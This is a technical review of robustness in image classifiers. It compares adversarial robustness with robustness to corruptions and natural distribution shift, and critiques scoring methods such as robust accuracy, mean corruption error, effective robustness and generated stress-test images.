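Spreading weight over more features can make ‖θ‖\* smaller. Suppose a spurious feature exactly copies the core feature in the training data. A model can then make the same predictions whether it puts all its weight on the core feature or splits it between the two. The table shows how far an attacker with a budget of 1 can move those predictions.

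| Weights (core, spurious) | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

Giving some weight to the spurious feature makes the model more robust under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit, because the attacker has to divide the budget between the features. It doesn't help under an ℓ∞ limit, where the attacker can change both features by the full amount.

The ℓ∞ result changes if the spurious feature varies on a larger scale. If it is always three times the core feature, a model can give it a weight of ⅓ and ignore the core feature. The same attack then moves the prediction only a third as far. Moayeri and colleagues found the same conditions in simulations, where reliance on spurious features rose with the budget for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but rose for ℓ∞ attacks only when those features had a larger scale. When the correlation broke, performance always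 dropped more for models that used spurious features.

A photograph's background is a plausible example of a large-scale spurious feature, since small perturbations can't replace it. Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering two architectures, two norms and five perturbation budgets for each norm. They measured how much accuracy fell when an object's background came from an image of a random class instead of another image of the same class.

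Nine of the ten networks trained on ℓ2 attacks and five of the ten trained on ℓ∞ attacks relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did by this measure. The random backgrounds lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Waterbirds gave similar results. The researchers kept each network's weights fixed and trained only a new final layer. The accuracy gap between birds on their usual background and birds on the other one was larger for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks than for the ordinary network. We would expect this difference between the norms from the linear theory, although deep networks don't satisfy its assumptions.

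The evidence from unedited photographs is harder to interpret. ObjectNet consists of pictures that people took of household objects in their own homes, from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. Adversarially trained networks lost a larger share of their normal accuracy on these pictures than ordinary networks did. On corrupted ImageNet images, both kinds of network lost about the same share. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to spurious correlations that hold in ImageNet but not in ObjectNet. The unusual angles may also explain part of it, since Engstrom and colleagues found that ℓ∞ training gives almost no protection against rotation.

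Moayeri and colleagues also reversed the experiment, adding a spurious feature to see whether it would make a network more robust. They gave most images in five CIFAR-10 classes a slight red tint and most in the other five a slight green one. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. The gap in accuracy between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as on unaltered images.

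This challenges the claim that spurious features in general cause adversarial vulnerability, but it doesn't contradict Ilyas and colleagues, whose account concerns features that a small perturbation can reverse.

### When the trade-off reverses

The two kinds of robustness don't always conflict, even in simple models. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study a classifier with two features. The core feature always agrees with the label, and the spurious one agrees with it in a fraction ζ of the training data. Each feature forms two Gaussian clusters, and a feature is more separable if its clusters are further apart relative to their spread.

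Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attacks change as the classifier learns. Wang and colleagues replace it with a simpler procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier on the original data.
2. Move every training point a short distance in the direction that hurts this classifier most.
3. Train a second linear classifier on the moved points.
4. Test both classifiers on data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time.

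With ℓ2 perturbations, the second classifier generally did worse than the first. With ℓ∞ perturbations, it could do better if the spurious correlation was only moderate, or if the correlation was strong but the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate, the second classifier did worse with both kinds of perturbation.

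A rough calculation shows why. An ℓ∞ attack moves both features by the same amount against the label, so it removes a larger share of the weaker signal. Suppose each feature's clusters have a standard deviation of 1 and are centred at plus and minus the feature's size. The spurious feature's average signal is then its size times (2ζ − 1), because the cases where it disagrees with the label cancel some of those where it agrees. The table shows the effect of moving each feature by 0.1.

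| Correlation ζ | Core size | Spurious size | Core signal lost | Spurious signal lost | Reliance on spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 50% | Falls |
| 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 5% | 11% | Falls |
| 0.95 | 1 | 2 | 10% | 6% | Rises |

An ℓ2 attack instead moves each feature in proportion to the weight the classifier gives it. The classifier gives the spurious feature less weight than its average signal alone would justify, because the cases of disagreement make it noisier. The attack therefore removes a smaller share of the spurious signal than of the core signal, and a classifier trained on the perturbed data relies more on the spurious feature.

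Wang and colleagues found similar patterns when they recomputed the perturbations at every training step, as real adversarial training does. But all their results are for linear classifiers on synthetic Gaussian data with two features. The perturbation budget in their theoretical comparison was 0.01, at most 2% of a feature's size. They also note that separability is hard to measure in real images, so a developer can't yet use the theory to predict whether adversarial training will help or hurt on a particular dataset.

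Still, the theory might explain why results differ so much between datasets and norms. Researchers could test it with composite images like those in Waterbirds, varying both the strength of the correlation and the visibility of the bird.

### Large pretrained networks

Most of these experiments used networks trained on a single dataset. Networks with much broader training might have no such conflict, or a different one. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 ImageNet classifiers, including many large pretrained ones. They measured accuracy under gradient attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, under common corruptions, and on pictures from new domains such as sketches and silhouettes. They divided each score by the network's accuracy on ordinary images.

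Robustness to corruptions correlated with robustness to new domains (rank correlation 0.80), but robustness to attack had almost no correlation with either (0.01 and −0.08). An overall correlation can hide opposite trends within groups of networks, so comparisons between matched networks are more informative. The table shows average scores before and after each change in training. A score of 1 means no loss of accuracy.

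| Change in training | Networks compared | Attack | Corruptions | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| Larger labelled dataset (transformers) | 16 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 |
| Self-supervised pretraining, then full fine-tuning | 25 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
| Training on images with text | 24 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 |

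In the last two columns, only the gains on new domains in the bottom two rows are statistically significant at the 5% level, but those gains are large. Networks trained on images with text did as well on sketches and silhouettes as on ordinary photographs, relative to their normal accuracy, while their average score under attack fell. Hesse and colleagues note that such networks may have seen similar pictures in training, although they still did better than other networks with similarly large training sets.

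Adversarial training can also remove some of the benefit of pretraining. Yin and colleagues found that, without pretraining, it raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that it lowered a pretrained vision transformer's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.2% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and from 51.8% to 28.0% on corrupted Tiny-ImageNet images.

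Part of this loss comes from lower accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, corruption reduced the adversarially trained transformer's accuracy by 10.5% of its normal level, slightly more than the 9.8% reduction for the original. On CIFAR-100, the relative drop was slightly smaller after adversarial training, 17.6% instead of 20.4%, but on Tiny-ImageNet it rose from 36.0% to 52.4%. The original network was more accurate on corrupted images from all three datasets.

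Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, found a similar problem in versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. They tested 22 models on several tasks. One test set, ImageNet-A, contains unaltered photographs that people recognise easily but ResNet-50 networks had misclassified. Another contains images of objects with a misleading word attached, such as a cat labelled "dog".

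Adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on the mislabelled objects, lower than ordinary CLIP on both. SigLIP 2, a newer network that also learns from images and text, did best overall. Jia and colleagues compared families of models that differ in more than one respect, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of any single training method. Still, the fine-tuned versions' lower scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that resisting small perturbations makes a network robust in general.

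One possible reason is that the fine-tuning discards some of what the network learned in pretraining. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that fine-tuning reduces CLIP's sensitivity to pixel changes by orders of magnitude, and argues that this also makes the network less able to represent what it has learned.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP networks with the same architecture but different training sets. Their relative vulnerability depended on the type of perturbation, and training on more images helped little unless the images were carefully selected.

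### A shared kind of cause, but no shared remedy

The claim of a common cause holds in a broad sense. Networks use whatever predicts the label in training, and attacks, weather and new settings can each disrupt something they use. But this claim is too broad to predict which change will cause a particular network to fail. It also has exceptions, since Nakkiran's bugs exploit no pattern that predicts the label in the data.

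The evidence for a link is stronger for Gaussian noise specifically. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a network's error rate under this noise predicts the typical distance to the nearest adversarial example fairly well, and a theorem relates the two around noisy images. Frequent errors in noise are therefore a good reason to doubt a claim of adversarial robustness, although rare errors don't prove that a network is secure.

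No method tested so far is a common remedy for attack, noise and natural shift. Adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine detail, but they may then rely more on backgrounds or broad contrast. Training on images with text helps with new domains but does little against attacks. Of the methods that Hesse and colleagues compared, self-supervised pretraining followed by full fine-tuning comes closest, because it raised all three average scores. But these networks kept only 24% of their accuracy under attack, compared with 52% for adversarially trained networks.

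## How robustness is scored without a fixed pixel budget

A robustness score combines many results, each for one image under one change, into a single number. It averages some of these results and takes the worst of others, and the choice of which to average can reverse the ranking of two models.

Suppose we test two models on the same ten images under fog, snow and blur. Model A fails on the same three images each time. Model B fails on images 1 and 2 under fog, 3 and 4 under snow, and 5 and 6 under blur. A scores 70% under every shift and B scores 80%, so B is better both on average and under the worst single shift. But if an attacker picks the shift separately for each image, A still scores 70%, while B fails on six images and scores 40%.

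The relevant figure depends on how the shift arises. A foggy morning affects every picture a car's camera takes, so a developer worried about weather should look at the figure for the worst single shift. Someone who uploads banned pictures can try a different filter on each one, so only the per-image figure measures robustness to that attacker.

Accuracy under each shift doesn't determine per-image accuracy, the share of images a model classifies correctly under every shift. A model with a 20% error rate under each of three shifts could have a per-image accuracy of 80% if the errors all fall on the same images, or 40% if no two errors fall on the same image. To compute it, researchers need a record of which images the model misclassified under each shift.

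The table lists what six scores average over and what they take the worst of.

| Score | Averages over | Takes the worst of |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | Test images | All points in one perturbation set, separately for each image |
| Mean corruption error | Test images, five severities and fifteen corruptions | Nothing |
| Worst-group accuracy | Test images within each group | The groups |
| Effective robustness | Images in a shifted test set, minus the accuracy that a trend predicts | Nothing |
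| Accuracy against unforeseen attacks | Test images and a list of attacks | The changes each attack can make, separately for each image |
| Adversarial accuracy on shifted data | Images in several shifted test sets | All points in a perturbation set around each shifted image |

Wasserstein-robust error doesn't fit these columns neatly, because its attacker shares one budget across all the images.

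### The standard score in 2026

Researchers still compare defences mainly by robust accuracy in an ℓ∞ ball. Bartoldson and colleagues' network leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard with 73.71% at the usual budget of 8/255, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. But the leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024, according to Bunzel. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure, 74.97% under AutoAttack, for a large vision transformer trained for 10,000 epochs, mostly on synthetic images.

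The 75.28% that Bunzel lists for the best CIFAR-10 model is higher still, but it overstates that model's robustness. The model, MeanSparse, is the network of Bartoldson and colleagues with an extra step that flattens small variations in its activations. RobustBench also reports its accuracy under an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence. This attack uses a smooth approximation of the extra step when computing gradients, and it lowers accuracy to 73.10%. That is 0.6 points below the original network's accuracy, whereas the 75.28% figure was 1.6 points above it.

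MeanSparse also falsely appeared to make two other networks more robust. On CIFAR-10, it seemed to raise one network's robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adaptive attack lowered it to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a rise from 42.66% to 44.78% and then a fall to 42.25%. RobustBench's organisers foresaw this problem and invite adaptive attacks so that developers can't succeed merely by tuning defences to AutoAttack.

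On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, the model Bunzel ranks first scores 62.12% under AutoAttack. It also uses MeanSparse, so its true robustness may be lower. Reznik and colleagues measured 62.3% for an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, Swin-L. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports 71.54% under AutoAttack, but its abstract gives no norm or budget, so we can't compare that result with the others.

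Robust accuracy also does not show how much a defence reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same architectures, and the robust ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on such images.

### Every budget at once

A budget of 8/255 is a convention, and two networks can swap places at 4/255 or 12/255. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, therefore score networks over all budgets in four steps:

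1. Run several attacks on each image, each looking for the smallest change that causes an error, and keep the smallest change found.
2. Plot the share of images that the network still gets right as the budget grows. This is its robustness curve.
3. Measure the area under the curve.
4. Divide it by the area for an imaginary best network, which on each image does as well as the best real network in the comparison.

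The area in step 3 equals the average distance to the nearest error found, counting images that the network gets wrong from the start as zero. Suppose network C has errors at distances 0.1 and 0.5 from two images, and network D has them at 0.3 and 0.3. Both average 0.3. The imaginary best network has distances of 0.3 and 0.5, which average 0.4, so C and D both score 75%. But C gets one image right at a budget of either 0.2 or 0.4, while D gets both right at 0.2 and neither at 0.4. The index removes the arbitrary budget, but a developer who knows how strong the attacks will be should still read the curve.

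Scionis and colleagues applied this to 20 CIFAR-10 networks and 10 ImageNet networks under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, as well as ℓ0, which counts how many values change, and ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of the changes. When they varied the budget in AutoAttack's ℓ2 test, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking. At the standard budget of 4/255, three ImageNet networks had ℓ∞ robust accuracies of 54.1%, 54.0% and 53.1%, but they scored 75.0, 83.9 and 82.0 on the index. The first network must therefore fall well behind the other two at different budgets.

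Changing the norm affects the ranking even more. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first under ℓ∞ ranked 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. Another network, trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, ranked second under ℓ0 and third under ℓ1, but 15th under ℓ∞.

The study also shows how much a worst-case score depends on the attack. For one ImageNet network at an ℓ2 budget of 3, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new combination of attacks. Under ℓ∞, where researchers have put most of their effort, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points.

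Four separate rankings don't measure how a network fares against an attacker who can choose the norm. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, measure this by counting an image only if the network classifies it correctly under all three of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. This is the per-image score from the ten-image example, with norms in place of weather. A CIFAR-10 network trained on the strongest of the three attacks for each image scored 47.2%. Averaging the weights of networks specialised for different norms needs less compute and scored 42.0%.

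The index of Scionis and colleagues is relative to the networks in the comparison, so adding one strong network can lower the others' scores. All its attacks use gradients, so a defence that disrupts gradients could appear more robust than it is. The index still measures changes in pixels. The area includes every budget up to the one at which the imaginary best network fails on its last image, and some of those budgets may be large enough to change the correct label.

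### Corruptions and natural shifts

ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, does away with the attacker. For each of its fifteen corruptions, they add up a network's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet. The average of the fifteen ratios is the mean corruption error:

mCE = (1/15) Σ_c [ Σ_s E(s, c) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(s, c) ]

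Here E(s, c) is the network's error rate under corruption c at severity s. Suppose the only corruptions were fog and blur, and a network had average error rates of 40% and 72% on them, compared with AlexNet's 80% and 90%. The ratios would be 50% and 80%, and the mean corruption error would be their average, 65%. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

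Because the score is an average rather than a worst case, it can improve even when accuracy on one corruption gets much worse. Yin and colleagues found, for example, that adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted images but lowered accuracy on images with fog.

The score also rewards ordinary accuracy. A network that recognises more clean photographs will usually recognise more foggy ones too, even if fog costs it just as much as before. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tried to remove this advantage in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They plotted each network's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on the ordinary one and fitted a trend, β, to networks trained in the standard way. Effective robustness is the height above that trend:

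effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on ordinary data)

Suppose the trend predicts 63% accuracy on shifted data for a network with 75% ordinary accuracy, and 75% for one with 85%. If the first network scores 68% on the shifted data, its effective robustness is +5 points. If the second scores 73%, its effective robustness is −2 points, even though it is more accurate on both test sets. Effective robustness therefore helps show whether a training method improves accuracy on shifted data beyond what the trend predicts, but plain accuracy on that data is the better measure for choosing a network to deploy.

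Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some shifts were synthetic, such as noise, blur and adversarial perturbations. Others were natural, such as the household photographs of ObjectNet and a new test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Methods designed for synthetic shifts often raised effective robustness to them, but gave little or none on natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied datasets helped in several cases, though the models still lost much of their accuracy.

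A year later, CLIP improved robustness far more than any training method in the 2020 study had. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) compared a version of CLIP that had never trained on ImageNet's labels with a ResNet-101 that had. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but CLIP scored 72.3% on ObjectNet, compared with 32.6% for the ResNet, and 60.2% on sketches, compared with 25.2%. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang, Ilharco et al., 2022) attributed these gains mainly to the variety of CLIP's training images, not to its use of text.

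These gains also exposed a weakness in effective robustness, which treats ImageNet as the ordinary data. CLIP learned from pictures across the web, so sketches may be no more unusual for it than ImageNet photographs. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) instead predicts accuracy under shift from accuracy on several test sets that together cover what the different models were trained on. The advantage of CLIP-like models then shrinks. CLIP's accuracy on sketches is still just as useful, but it is weaker evidence that CLIP performs well on kinds of image absent from its training data.

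### Attacks that the developer didn't train on

A network trained against PGD has an advantage when it is tested against PGD. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark for ImageNet networks with eighteen new attacks outside the ℓp balls. Some add patterns such as snow or wood grain, which the attacker adjusts to make the particular network fail. The benchmark's rules forbid training on the test attacks, and its main score is the average accuracy over a fixed list of them. Kaufmann and colleagues found that existing robustness measures did not capture how well a network would do on this test.

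Their average over attacks would rank model B above model A in the ten-image example. Laidlaw and colleagues, who also tested on attacks left out of training, counted an image only if the network withstood all five of their attacks, which would put A first. The second rule is better for security because a real attacker can try one attack after another. The average measures partial progress better, since a network that learns to resist four attacks out of five may gain nothing under the stricter rule.

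Another benchmark, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), tests adversarially trained networks by applying the familiar attacks to every image in 23 shifted datasets. It separately tests the networks on six kinds of attack that they had not trained on. A network can fail this benchmark because of the shift, the attack or the two together.

Across 706 networks, robust accuracy fell sharply but predictably under distribution shift. Networks with higher robust accuracy on ordinary data also tended to have higher robust accuracy on shifted data, along a nearly straight line. This is a good reason to keep the standard score as a quick first test. But the same line implies that existing methods would remain far from robust on shifted data even with much better standard scores. The line also describes only adversarially trained networks, and it doesn't predict accuracy on shifted images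 that haven't been attacked, which adversarial training can reduce.

### Test images made to order

Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, look for failures between tiny pixel changes and entirely new kinds of picture. Their program makes photographs that differ plainly from the originals but should keep the same label:

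1. Start from a caption, such as "a photo of a dragonfly".
2. Have a language model write ten variations that add another object, alter the dragonfly's appearance or change the scene, without removing the word "dragonfly".
3. Discard any caption whose perplexity under a second language model is 80 or more. Perplexity measures how surprising the model finds a text, so this removes garbled and far-fetched captions.
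4. Generate an image from each remaining caption, and discard it if an object detector finds no dragonfly.
5. Keep the image on which a surrogate classifier, such as a ResNet-50, has the highest loss.
6. Return to step 2 with that image's caption, keeping its edits, for up to three rounds.

In the paper's example, the dragonfly sits on a porcelain teacup in front of a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny orbiting planets. The plausibility filter evidently checks the wording, not whether someone could photograph the scene.

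Accuracy fell by about 45% on image classification and by about 23% on visual question answering, in which a model answers written questions about a picture. The models included stronger networks that were not used to choose the images. The average accuracy of four ImageNet classifiers was 77.0% after one round, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. ResNet-50s trained to resist attacks or corruptions did not do significantly better than an ordinary ResNet-50.

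Sivakumar and colleagues generated pictures from plain captions with no edits, and accuracy fell by no more than 1%, so a picture is not hard to recognise simply because a program drew it. But a generator that draws a good dragonfly may draw a poor one when the picture must also include a teacup and several planets. The choice of generator had a large effect in the first round, where accuracy was 77.0% with one and 61.3% with another, although the gap had almost closed by the third.

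Wrong labels are a more serious problem. Seven people looked at 699 images that the program had made without the detector, and the researchers compared their answers with the detector's. The answers matched on 521 images. The detector rejected 99 that did show the object and passed 79 that did not. The paper gives a figure of 84%, which it calls recall in one place (the share of good images that the detector passes) and precision in another (the share of passed images that are good). If the figure is precision, 16% of the passed images lacked the object. If it is recall, the counts imply about 13%.

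Selection probably raises that share. An image with no dragonfly will usually have a high loss for the label "dragonfly", so step 5 favours the detector's mistakes. If 15% of passed images lack the object and five candidates pass, the chance that at least one is mislabelled is 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%, assuming the mistakes are independent. The share of mislabelled images in the final set could be much lower, since mistakes may cluster in a few difficult classes and a valid image may still have the highest loss. The human check doesn't give this share because it tested the detector rather than the finished test set.

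Some images may have two correct labels. Adding another object lowered accuracy more than changing the scene or the object's appearance did. Among the edits that were hardest for all six surrogates, the most common was adding a hot-air balloon, and "balloon" is an ImageNet class. A network that labels a picture of a dog and a balloon as "balloon" has not clearly made a mistake. The people in the study could answer that they saw both the true object and the one the model predicted, but the comparison with the detector doesn't separate those cases.

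The question-answering test has better safeguards. The researchers kept only questions whose answer was a physical object and on which at least eight of ten earlier annotators had agreed. They also dropped questions about colours and counts, which the edits could change. But the test relies on the same detector to confirm the answer.

The control for plain generated images therefore works, but the paper doesn't separate real failures from wrong or ambiguous labels, which could account for a substantial part of the 45%. Sivakumar and colleagues could check this by having people label a sample of the final images and recalculating accuracy on those with one clear answer. Until then, the method is more convincing as a way to find candidate failures than as a measure of how often models fail.

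### What the ball still offers

Researchers can compare a new network's epsilon-ball results with old ones if they use the same attack and the same images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* departed slightly from the leaderboard's test, using a quarter of the images and three of AutoAttack's four attacks, and its figures were about half a point higher. That difference is larger than the gap between some neighbouring entries. Fixed image sets such as ImageNet-C allow comparisons that are at least as exact, because they need no attack. Comparisons are least reliable when each laboratory generates its own images, and the gap between two generators was almost 16 points.

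Robustness is harder to prove without a fixed pixel budget. Researchers can certify that a network is robust within an epsilon-ball or to colour shifts, but nobody can certify one for images generated from all plausible captions. A score on generated images reflects only the failures that one search found, and someone still has to check that the labels are correct.

The ball's third advantage is that developers can't easily keep an inflated score. MeanSparse did well against a fixed attack, but robustness had to hold at every point in the ball, so a better attack could correct the score without changing what it measured. If developers instead train on fog that resembles the fog in a fixed set of corrupted test images, their score rises, and a better attack can't correct it. Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks depend on developers not training on those attacks, which anyone can download. Generating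 new images for every test would reduce this problem but would make old and new scores harder to compare.

The other scores cover failures that no small ball contains, such as a network becoming worse in fog or failing when a familiar object is in an odd place. A developer who looked only at ℓ∞ accuracy would miss these failures. For most uses they matter more than a perturbation of 8/255, so a cleaner score is not enough reason to prefer the ball. A reasonable compromise is to use the ball to check claims about defences and the broader tests to decide whether a network is fit for a particular use.

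Developers could also make the broader tests more informative, with little extra work, by publishing which images each network misclassified under each shift instead of only the averages. Others could then calculate the average, the result under the worst single shift and the per-image figure themselves. They would also notice a network like model B, which makes few errors under any one shift but makes them on different images each time.
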